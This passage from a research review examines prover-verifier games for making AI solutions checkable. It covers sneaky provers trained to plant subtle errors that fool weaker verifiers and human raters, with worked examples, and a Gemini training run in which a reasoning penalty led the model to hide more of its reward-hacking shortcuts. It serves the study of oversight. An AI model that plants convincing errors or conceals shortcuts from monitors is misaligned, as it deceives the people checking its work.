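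The second half of the proof assumes that a verifier can avoid all penalties. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a similar theorem for a variant of the game and explicitly assumes that a perfect classifier is available. So the theorem shows that if the weak model is capable of reliable checking, the game has no equilibrium in which it checks unreliably, but it doesn't show that a weak model can check a strong one.

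Real language models also violate the theorem's other assumptions. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but a language model samples its words at random and can implement only some of those rules. No known result guarantees that training neural networks will reach such an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues train the two players in turn and hope to end up near one.

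Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, proved that the original result by Anil and colleagues no longer holds once the verifier makes some mistakes. In their counterexample, one true statement comes up so often that the verifier keeps its average penalty low by accepting almost everything, including false statements. Trained verifiers always make some mistakes, so even a verifier with a low average error may have a few types of problem on which a prover can fool it almost every time.

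### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family as both the prover and the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems, and the researchers added 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated. They trained the verifier on half of the problems and the prover on the other half.

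Each round has four steps:

1. **Collect solutions.** In the opening round, they all come from the starting model. Later rounds replace some of them with solutions from the provers of every earlier round. Half of the solutions from each source are right and half are wrong.
2. **Train the verifier.** It learns to give the right solution to a problem a higher score than a wrong one.
3. **Train the prover.** For each problem, the prover gets either the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and reinforcement learning (the same algorithm as for CriticGPT) raises its reward in that role.
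4. **Stop and recycle.** In the main experiment, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. These solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifier's score V can be any number, and training adjusts it to reduce

−log σ(V(x, right solution) − V(x, wrong solution)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A small extra term keeps the scores near zero. Developers train a reward model in RLHF the same way, except that here they use the known answer instead of a rater to determine which solution should score higher.

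The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network given different instructions. The sneaky prover is told to write a detailed solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a "study aid" for the user, and is warned that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The helpful prover's accuracy drops towards the end of each round, possibly because the two roles share weights.

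After each round, the prover and the verifier return to their starting weights, and only the collection of solutions carries over. A trick that fooled one verifier becomes a labelled training example for the next, so the prover has to find a new one. Keeping solutions from all earlier rounds should also stop old tricks from working again.

### Three ways to reward the prover

The reward that worked best compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. The researchers subtract the average verifier score from each score to get a centred score V′. Then

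R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution does not fit the role

R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions, A to D, and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0.5. The same four solutions earn different rewards in the two roles:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
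| A (right) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B (wrong) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (right) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D (wrong) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write more solutions like A, and the sneaky prover learns to write more like B. The reward depends so heavily on being convincing that the helpful prover gets less for C, which is correct but scores below average, than for B, which is wrong but more convincing. This breaks the theorem's condition that a solution that fits the prover's role must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues broke the condition deliberately because doing so made training work better.

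They also tried a reward that puts correctness first, as the theorem requires. A solution that fits the role earns its verifier score, and any other solution earns −2, which is lower than the verifier's scores in practice. A third reward was just the verifier's score, with no roles at all. For the same four solutions:

| Solution | Correctness first, helpful | Correctness first, sneaky | Verifier's score only |
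|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B (wrong) | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| C (right) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D (wrong) | −2 | −1 | −1 |

When training put correctness first, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The sneaky prover needed fewer training steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the trend reversed only from round 5. The researchers think the helpful and sneaky roles developed different writing styles. Since nearly all the helpful solutions were right and nearly all the sneaky ones were wrong, the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of looking for errors.

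To test this explanation, the researchers trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. Under the correctness-first reward, it could tell the roles apart easily throughout training. Under the main reward, it was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to guessing by the last. An unconvincing solution earns nothing in either role under the main reward, which may push both roles towards the style that the verifier scores highly. The verifier would then have to judge solutions by their maths. The evidence fits this explanation, but the researchers may also have chosen poor settings for the correctness-first reward, and they never tested the solutions it produced on people.

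The variant that rewards the prover only for the verifier's score is the closest to ordinary RLHF. It gives a higher reward to the wrong solution B than to the right solution C, so the prover eventually learns to write convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call this variant "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They let the prover's accuracy fall below 20%, added right and wrong solutions from the whole run to the verifier's training data, and started again.

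This made the verifier harder to fool in the same way, and in most cases the prover took longer to go wrong in later rounds. But the verifier did not consistently get better at resisting provers trained with the other two rewards. In a small pilot with design flaws, people did not judge the resulting solutions more accurately in later rounds.

### How hard the verifier became to fool

To test the verifiers trained with the main reward, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that played only the sneaky role and shared no weights with a helpful prover. They ran this attack with each of the three rewards and counted the training steps until it succeeded. For the two rewards with roles, success meant that at least 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and that the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct solutions.

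Over five rounds, attacks generally took longer to succeed, and larger verifiers resisted them better. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. The verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. OpenAI wrote that training ends once the sneaky prover can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier. A more cautious reading is that the prover could no longer find such solutions in the time it had. Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks "far from complete", and an attacker with more steps or another method might still succeed.

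A separate test used only the helpful prover's solutions, with no attacker. The researchers took equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and checked whether the one the verifier rated highest was right. Verifiers from later rounds chose correctly more often, so they had also improved at spotting the prover's ordinary mistakes.

The sneaky solutions changed as well. In one problem, John takes three exams in three hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. An early sneaky solution is wrong in almost every line. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33, its final answer.

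By round 3, a typical trick was harder to see. Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they split the cost equally. The sneaky solution goes as follows:

1. It adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, which is right.
2. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25. The right result is 2.875.
3. It rounds up to 4 gallons, explaining that nobody can buy part of a gallon. The explanation is sound, but with the right division it would have given 3 gallons.
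4. It multiplies 4 by $50 to get $200 and divides by two, so that each of them pays $100. The correct amount is $75.

The only false step is the division, and the later steps follow logically from it. A reader who only checks whether the reasoning makes sense will probably accept the solution, but redoing the arithmetic would reveal the error. In later rounds, the errors in sneaky solutions became fewer and more concentrated. When GPT-4 rated small portions of each solution, the average score rose, but the worst portion still scored very low.

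Some of the late tricks were crude. Another solution from round 3 had to count the days from 1 November to 28 February. It included the false statements that November has 11 days and that 28 − 11 = 14, yet the verifier gave it a high score. Whether a solution is convincing depends on the verifier, and a small verifier can miss errors that most people would notice at once.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest training critics on errors inserted by the sneaky prover, which would automate the tampering that McAleese and colleagues paid people to do.

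### Why the verifier's size matters

| Verifier's compute compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak prover, unreadable solutions |
| From one thousandth to about one sixtieth | The helpful prover improves and the sneaky prover finds it harder to succeed |
| Equal | Accurate prover, unreadable solutions, verifier no harder to fool over time |

With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to produce empty phrases. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The prover's solution contains repeated promises to define "useful concepts", switches to dollars, and ends with the father having "paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier this weak may be unable to check the maths, in which case the prover is rewarded only for matching whatever surface features the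 verifier scores highly.

When the verifier is about as capable as the prover, Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, so it keeps finding new ones to exploit. The prover also has less pressure to write simply if the verifier can follow complicated work, which would help to explain why the solutions became hard to read.

These explanations are plausible but untested. The researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mix for the other sizes. The smallest and largest verifiers might have done better with a mix tuned for them.

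### The need for known answers

Each round of training uses the known answer both to label solutions for the verifier and to decide whether a prover's solution fits the prover's assigned role. If nobody knows the answer, the developer cannot tell whether to reward or penalize a convincing solution.

The labels also depend only on the final answer. A program compares it with the known answer without checking the steps, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct. The verifier therefore learns to predict whether the answer is right. In school maths a right answer usually requires sound reasoning, but in other fields it may not. The method couldn't label proofs of a known theorem, because they have no final answer to compare.

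Kirchner and colleagues used only grade-school problems, which they describe as relatively easy, with quite standardised solutions. They expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write clearly in subjects without them, but they did not test this. Another idea is to replace known answers with indirect signs of correctness, such as whether a model reaches the same answer repeatedly, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass that test. Even with known answers, the method works only where people can justify an answer in words, which they struggle to do for some easy tasks, such as recognising faces.

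### Changing the game

Several later projects kept the alternating training but changed the models involved. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies the sneaky role to single steps of a solution. The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the scoring model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. As in OpenAI's experiment, the scoring model trains on errors from both current and earlier attackers. Other models that used the scoring model to choose their steps on maths problems were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with the best rival method.

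Both players in that project were the same 8-billion-parameter model, so progress is sometimes possible when the models are the same size. The researchers measured how well the scoring model guided a solver, but not whether people could follow the solutions. The method also needs more ground truth than OpenAI's, because it checks each altered step against a complete reference solution.

DeepSeek's system for mathematical proofs, which learned from expert scores and has no sneaky prover, also has no size gap between prover and verifier. Shao and colleagues start the prover as a copy of the verifier and strengthen checking by repeating it. For the hardest problems, they revise a proof until it passes all 64 separate checks or they reach a limit on revisions. This method doesn't need final answers, but a proof that satisfies an equally capable model may still be too hard for a weaker one to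 check. *RL Tango* (2025) falls between the two approaches. Its solver and verifier each have about 7 billion parameters, but the verifier starts out worse at maths and is updated once for every three solver updates.

Other researchers let the verifier ask questions. A standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A prover claims that two graphs have different structures, and the verifier doesn't know how to tell. The verifier secretly picks one of them, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks the prover which graph the result came from. A capable prover can always answer correctly if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses protocols like this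 to test AI agents as provers.

OpenAI's game allows only one message, from the prover to the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day designed a version with several rounds of messages, in which the players' penalties depend on their worst case instead of their average. They proved that its equilibria do correspond to valid proof systems, even when the verifier makes some errors. They also designed another version in which the verifier questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other.

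The researchers then tested these games on code. GPT-4o-mini inserted subtle bugs into correct Python programs, with a median change of seven characters. They trained GPT-4o as the prover and another copy of GPT-4o-mini as the verifier over eight rounds. With either of the two new games, the verifier's accuracy improved by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. All the other games they tried, including debate and the one-message game, brought smaller gains. The training was simpler than the theory calls for, and it still used test cases as ground truth.

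More recent work tests the conversation without any training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told it to argue for wrong ones. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it for up to 12 rounds and accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. These results are encouraging for an untrained verifier, but the prover could not learn from its failures, and in OpenAI's experiment that learning exposed the verifier's weaknesses.

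Long conversations help only if the verifier has some chance of catching a false claim in each round. If a false claim survives one round of questions with probability q, and the rounds are independent, it survives T rounds with probability qᵀ. Its chance of surviving five rounds is about 3% if q = 0.5, but about 90% if q = 0.98. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found this limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The verifier had too little knowledge of the subjects, and its verdicts were little better than chance.

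Outside maths and code, *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the game to image classification. One prover picks out features that help the verifier name what is in a picture, another picks misleading ones, and the verifier may answer "don't know". Soundness then means that the misleading prover can rarely make the verifier answer wrongly, though it may make the verifier abstain. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) replaces the misleading prover with random noise added to the evidence that a model reads. This takes less compute and avoids training a model to deceive, but the noise is not targeted at a particular verifier's weaknesses.

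Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, which could also make the powerful model better at manipulating people. In OpenAI's version, the same network learns to write both clear, correct solutions and convincing wrong ones, and only its instructions determine which it produces.

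## Whether people could check the trained solutions, and what it cost

OpenAI's game helps people only if they too can judge the solutions that convince a small model, so Kirchner and colleagues showed paid raters the trained models' solutions.

### The 45-second test

The problems came from the test set of GSM, the collection of school word problems used in training. The researchers gathered solutions from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a model trained only to reach the right answer. They sampled this last model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. For each problem, they kept at most one right and one wrong solution from each model. They dropped about a third of the problems in each round because all 128 attempts were right or all 128 were wrong.

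The researchers divided the solutions at random among 75 raters, and each rater saw an even mix of right and wrong solutions from each model. Raters had 45 seconds to read a problem and its solution and click "True" or "False". They could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and the instructions told them to guess if time ran out. OpenAI paid them for completing tasks and did not tell them whether they had judged correctly. Nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited the effects of practice and tiredness. The researchers excluded four raters who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per rater.

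One task is to find the total weight of a container and the animals in it. A pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad weigh 50 pounds each. A yellow snake weighs 10 pounds more than the frog, a red bird weighs 20 pounds less than the frog, and the container weighs 20 pounds. The solution reaches the right total of 260 pounds, but it includes the statement that the pink frog "is a green toad". The problem and solution together are about 240 words long and include a long sum, so many people would need more than 45 seconds to read them once.

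The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The researchers classed a solution as right or wrong by its final answer, but they asked raters to judge the whole solution. A strict rater who rejected this one for confusing frogs with toads would have been marked wrong. The researchers told raters to be lenient about language and concentrate on the maths, which should have reduced the problem for solutions with a few odd phrases. It would have helped less with solutions that were mostly gibberish but ended in the right number.

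### What happened to legibility

The model trained only for correctness became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it started solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Raters could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They were noticeably slower and less accurate when judging the trained model's solutions, especially for problems the model could not reliably solve.

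OpenAI announced that raters made "nearly twice as many errors" on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. That increase came from training only for correctness, so the figure does not mean that legibility training halved the errors people had made with the original model. Guessing on an even mix of right and wrong solutions gives errors half the time, so if errors nearly doubled, raters probably started with an error rate of about a quarter or less.

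Some of the increase may come from the choice of problems. A very accurate model gets the easy problems right every time, so those drop out of its test, leaving the harder ones. Raters may do worse on harder problems even if the writing is just as clear. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the writing had plainly gotten worse, but comparing results on one fixed set of problems would be a better test.

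With legibility training, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from one round to the next. By the last round, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved far more problems than the starting model did. Accuracy must therefore have fallen below the starting model's level in the early rounds before recovering. The abstract reports only that human accuracy increased over the course of training, which is true of the rounds but could suggest that the final solutions were easier to check than the original ones.

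OpenAI likewise wrote that the training made text "easier for humans to evaluate". That is true relative to the model trained only for correctness, but compared with the starting model, the trained model was more accurate and equally legible.

The solutions to the problem about Shawna's father show how the style changed. The starting model's solution takes only two lines, which say that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45. By round 5, the helpful prover's solution is longer but leaves the reader fewer gaps to fill, because it states Aliya's age, repeats each relationship from the problem, and does each multiplication separately.

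The starting model also got much of its clarity from light training on human-written proofs and derivations. Raters were therefore reading a familiar style, which the game then helped to preserve. In fields where people have written few examples, there may be no such style to preserve.

The human test lacks a control to show how much the game contributed. Training for correctness makes solutions less legible gradually, so a developer could stop training early and accept a less accurate model whose solutions people can still read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged this alternative but knew of no principled way to decide when to stop. If an early-stopped model were as accurate as the helpful prover and its solutions were as easy to judge, the game would have added nothing for human readers.

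### The pilot with sneaky solutions

In the main test, the wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes. Raters did not see any of the sneaky prover's solutions. The evidence about how people handle those comes from an earlier pilot:

| | Main test | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 75, minus four excluded | 10 |
| Time per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Order | Random assignment | Earliest training round first, over a month |
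| Wrong solutions | Ordinary mistakes | Included deliberate ones |
| Raters' accuracy in later rounds | Rose | Fell on sneaky solutions |

Raters in the pilot labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but the share fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot "potentially flawed" because the order of the rounds mixes the effect of training with practice and fatigue. If raters improved with practice, the later solutions were even harder to judge than the results suggest. If they grew tired or bored over the month, the solutions may not have become harder at all. Ten raters are too few to separate these effects well.

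The abstract nevertheless states without qualification that human accuracy decreases on the sneaky prover's solutions. The caveat appears in a figure caption, the discussion of the result, and an appendix. OpenAI's announcement says that these solutions "initially confuse human evaluators", which could suggest that the confusion wore off.

The sneaky answers about Shawna's father make the finding believable. In round 1, the solution correctly works out that Shawna is 9 but then claims that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, the solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, so a rater has to compare the solution with the problem to notice the mistake.

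Kirchner and colleagues call outputs legible to people if people accept them as correct and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. The main test is informative about ordinary right and wrong solutions, but only the pilot tested deliberate deception, and people in the pilot did worse as training went on. If that result is real, it is bad news for people who have to check such work. Unlike the small verifier, the raters had no training on earlier tricks and never learned which solutions had fooled them.

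### What a time limit can stand in for

School maths is easy for adults, so with enough time most raters could redo each calculation and judge nearly every solution correctly. The 45-second limit makes the task hard enough that differences in the writing can affect accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues describe accuracy under a time limit as only one of many ways to measure legibility.

The limit is a reasonable model of the conditions facing a reviewer with too much to read. A programmer who has to approve dozens of changes a day, or a rater paid by the task, may give each item less attention than it needs. Writing that makes errors quick to spot is valuable to them.

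Time pressure is a poorer model of a reader who lacks the necessary knowledge. A rater who runs out of time on the paint problem from the previous section could find the false division with a pencil and another minute. Someone reading a proof that depends on unfamiliar mathematics may be no closer to judging it after a week. Clear writing removes the rater's main difficulty, and it helps the reader of the proof too, but that reader still has to understand the unfamiliar mathematics.

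A strict time limit also penalises long solutions, even when the extra length is useful. The correctness-only model solved each problem in several ways. A rater with five minutes might have found that helpful, since agreement between independent methods is good evidence for an answer, but for a rater with 45 seconds the extra methods are mostly an obstacle. Testing the same solutions at several time limits would show whether they were confusing or just long. If raters with more time judged them as accurately as the shorter solutions, the correctness-only model's legibility problem would be less serious than it appears.

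### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. If A is the accuracy of the best model without a legibility requirement and L is the accuracy of the legible one, the tax is A − L. Kim and Lee put OpenAI's figures at about 80% and 60%, which makes the tax 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that its method achieved half of the improvement that training for correctness alone produced. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems:

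(60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 1/2.

The tax is large enough to cancel the benefit for someone who only wants right answers. Suppose that a rater judges a model's solutions with accuracy a, for right and wrong ones alike, and that a share c of the solutions are right. Among the solutions that the rater accepts, the odds of being right are

c / (1 − c) × a / (1 − a).

The table applies this to 100 solutions from each model. The rater accuracies are assumptions, chosen so that the rater makes nearly twice as many errors on the correctness-only model's solutions:

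| | Legible prover | Correctness-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 60 | 80 |
| Assumed rater accuracy | 80% | 62% |
| Right solutions accepted | 48 | 50 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8 | 8 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are right | 86% | 87% |

Raters get almost the same result with either model. The correctness-only model does slightly better if raters make fewer errors overall, and slightly worse if they misjudge more than about a quarter of the legible prover's solutions.

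Legibility matters more when the correct answers aren't known. The 60% and 80% figures come from comparing answers with known correct ones. Without known answers, a user can't tell that the less readable model is right more often, and has to rely more on reading the solutions.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. Their prover reasoned and explained its solution in the same text, so pressure to explain things simply may have limited its reasoning. They suggested training one model for accuracy and a second to turn its work into a solution that people can follow.

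Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver on school maths, rewarding only right answers, and then froze it. They then used a translator model to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a smaller verifier could check. Like the prover in OpenAI's game, the translator had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky translator the right answer so that it didn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

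This required changing the definitions. In OpenAI's version, completeness requires the prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever the solver's answer is right, which allows for a solver that sometimes fails. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, so Kim and Lee penalised the translator in training when it argued for one more convincingly than usual.

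They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of the solver's improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% | – |
| Solver | 57.0% | 100% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% | 27% |

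The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy from making solutions legible almost disappeared. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier was learning.

The ordinary game did much worse in Kim and Lee's experiment than in OpenAI's, where it kept half of the improvement. Kim and Lee's prover had to write its solution directly, without working through the problem first, and they say this may have been another main cause of the legibility tax. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately before it writes. If that closed most of the gap, developers would not need a separate translator.

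Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed that the text generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. An earlier trial with a verifier a third of the size brought only limited improvement. The experiment therefore shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but not whether it also preserves or improves legibility for people.

In this method, a translation counts as "faithful" if it reaches the solver's answer, even if it doesn't report how the solver got there. The translator could discard the solver's reasoning entirely and write a new argument for the same answer. A reader could still use that argument to check whether the answer is right, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on where it came from, but couldn't rely on it to learn how the solver works.

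### A readable solution and readable reasoning

This difference matters more for reasoning models, which developers have trained since 2024 to work through a problem at length before answering. These models write a long working text, often called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and then a final answer for the user. Either one can be clear while the other is hard to follow.

People read a solution to find out whether it is correct, and a reasoning trace to find out how the model reached its answer, including whether it took a shortcut or considered doing something it shouldn't. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, one text served both purposes, so the researchers could not train the solution without also training the reasoning.

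People outside the companies that make leading models often cannot read the models' reasoning traces. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their makers provided only summaries of the reasoning. A summary can be easy to read while omitting what a monitor would want to know.

The researchers instead collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave a much weaker model the first part of each trace, had it try to finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. A trace scores higher the more often the weaker model reaches the right answer, averaged over all the cut-off points. This measures whether the trace spells out the steps a weaker reader needs. A trace could also score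 well just by giving the answer early, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same when the researchers left out every part containing the answer.

More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and ranked 11th for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third for usefulness. The correlation between the models' accuracy ranks and usefulness ranks is only about −0.17, too small to mean much with 12 models. The abstract's statement that the highest-performing models rank lowest fits the two GPT-OSS models better than it fits the rest.

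So there is no clear sign of a general legibility tax on reasoning traces. The measure is also based on small models continuing a trace, not on people checking one. It did help predict how well weak models could verify traces in maths and logic, but it was less useful where the trace depended on facts.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Some traces have looked like nonsense. A contributor to the forum discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The contributor doubts that this is an efficient private code, because it repeats a word, and thinks o3's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. Something similar happened to the model OpenAI trained only for correctness on school maths.

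How common such text is remains uncertain, because the best-known measurement turned out to have a fault. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had DeepSeek-R1 answer 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. Many traces scored as highly illegible. Jose ran R1 through an outside hosting company, Targon, and the blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same code and a different host, Novita:

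| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both companies were supposed to be running the same model. The host that produced more of the strange text did worse on the questions, which is evidence that the text wasn't a sophisticated way of thinking. Of the 60 least legible traces from the original host, 42 led to wrong answers. On the questions where that host's traces were on average this illegible, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the second host. The most likely explanation is a faulty installation that damaged both the reasoning and the answers.

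Jose found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence. He also pointed out that unreadable reasoning could still help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help it more. He thought his results for Qwen, another family of models, probably depended less on the host, though he was not confident. The o3 example and OpenAI's correctness-only model show that unreadable text can emerge in training, but the R1 figures should no longer count as evidence that it is common.

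### Google's penalty on written reasoning

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues warned against rewarding models for writing clear and acceptable traces, even if traces can drift into gibberish. They thought any optimisation pressure on the chain of thought might limit performance and encourage a model to hide its intentions.

Google later saw something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without properly doing the task, had mistakenly applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

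Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

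These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all the model's answers. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. This calculation is rough, because features associated with shortcuts are not confirmed shortcuts. But it shows how someone who searched the traces for suspicious words could conclude that the problem was shrinking while it was growing.

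In a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed in this way, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Cheng notes that Gemini models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling their chains of thought, so a similar penalty might change another developer's models less. The result also concerns a penalty for admitting to shortcuts, not a reward for explaining a solution clearly. OpenAI's legibility training scored the whole text, including any reasoning in it, so it could in principle have had a similar effect. Using a separate translator avoids putting that pressure on the solver, but people would still have to read the solver's own reasoning to check whether it cheated.

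## Flaws that critics leave unsaid and errors trained to escape notice

The model in Google's training run took many shortcuts that it never mentioned. Similarly, a critic model may detect that a summary is flawed but leave the flaw out of the critique it writes for a rater.

### Detecting a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much is lost between detecting a flaw and stating it. They compared three abilities of the same model, which they called generating, discriminating and critiquing. These have no common scale, so the researchers turned each into a way of producing an answer and compared the answers:

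| Ability | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|
| Generating | The model writes one answer |
| Discriminating | The model writes two and keeps the one it scores as less likely to be flawed |
| Critiquing | The model writes two and criticises each, a person judges the critiques, and the answer with the less severe valid critique wins |

On the synthetic tasks, such as addition, a program judged the critiques instead of a person.

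Choosing between two answers to the same question is a fairer test than judging whether a single answer is right. A model can often detect that a question is hard and predict that any answer to it is probably wrong, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it writes two independent answers, both are wrong 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so a perfect discriminator would end up with a right answer 84% of the time. The researchers expressed such results as a win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats an unselected one, with ties counting as half a win. When answers are simply right or wrong,

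win rate = (1 + accuracy with selection − accuracy without) / 2.

The perfect discriminator's win rate is (1 + 0.84 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.62. If selection by critiques reaches only 75% accuracy, its win rate is (1 + 0.75 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.575, and the gap between discriminating and critiquing is 0.045. This small gap corresponds to losing 9 of the 24 percentage points of accuracy that detection could have added in this example.

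Raters compared the quality of summaries, since summaries are rarely just right or wrong. On every task that the models could do at all, selecting by either the flaw score or the critiques gave better answers than no selection. On summaries, the flaw score did better than the critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap stayed about the same size across the five models tested.

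Among the synthetic tasks, the flaw score also did better on 3-SAT, but critiques did better on addition and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. With larger models, critiques may have improved relative to the flaw score on most of these tasks, though they did relatively worse on RACE.

Critiques can do better than the flaw score because someone checks them. A model can suggest a flaw it has little confidence in, and the checker can find out whether it is real, but no one checks the flaw score in this way. Saunders and colleagues consider this a real advantage of having a person involved. Checking should also have helped the critiques of summaries, which would probably have fallen further behind the flaw score without it. Letting a person review eight critiques of each summary instead of one narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it.

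A separate test used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries that raters had written. The largest model's flaw score was a more reliable guide to which summary was honest than the helpfulness score of its best critique. Generating more critiques improved the critique-based method, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of the flaw score.

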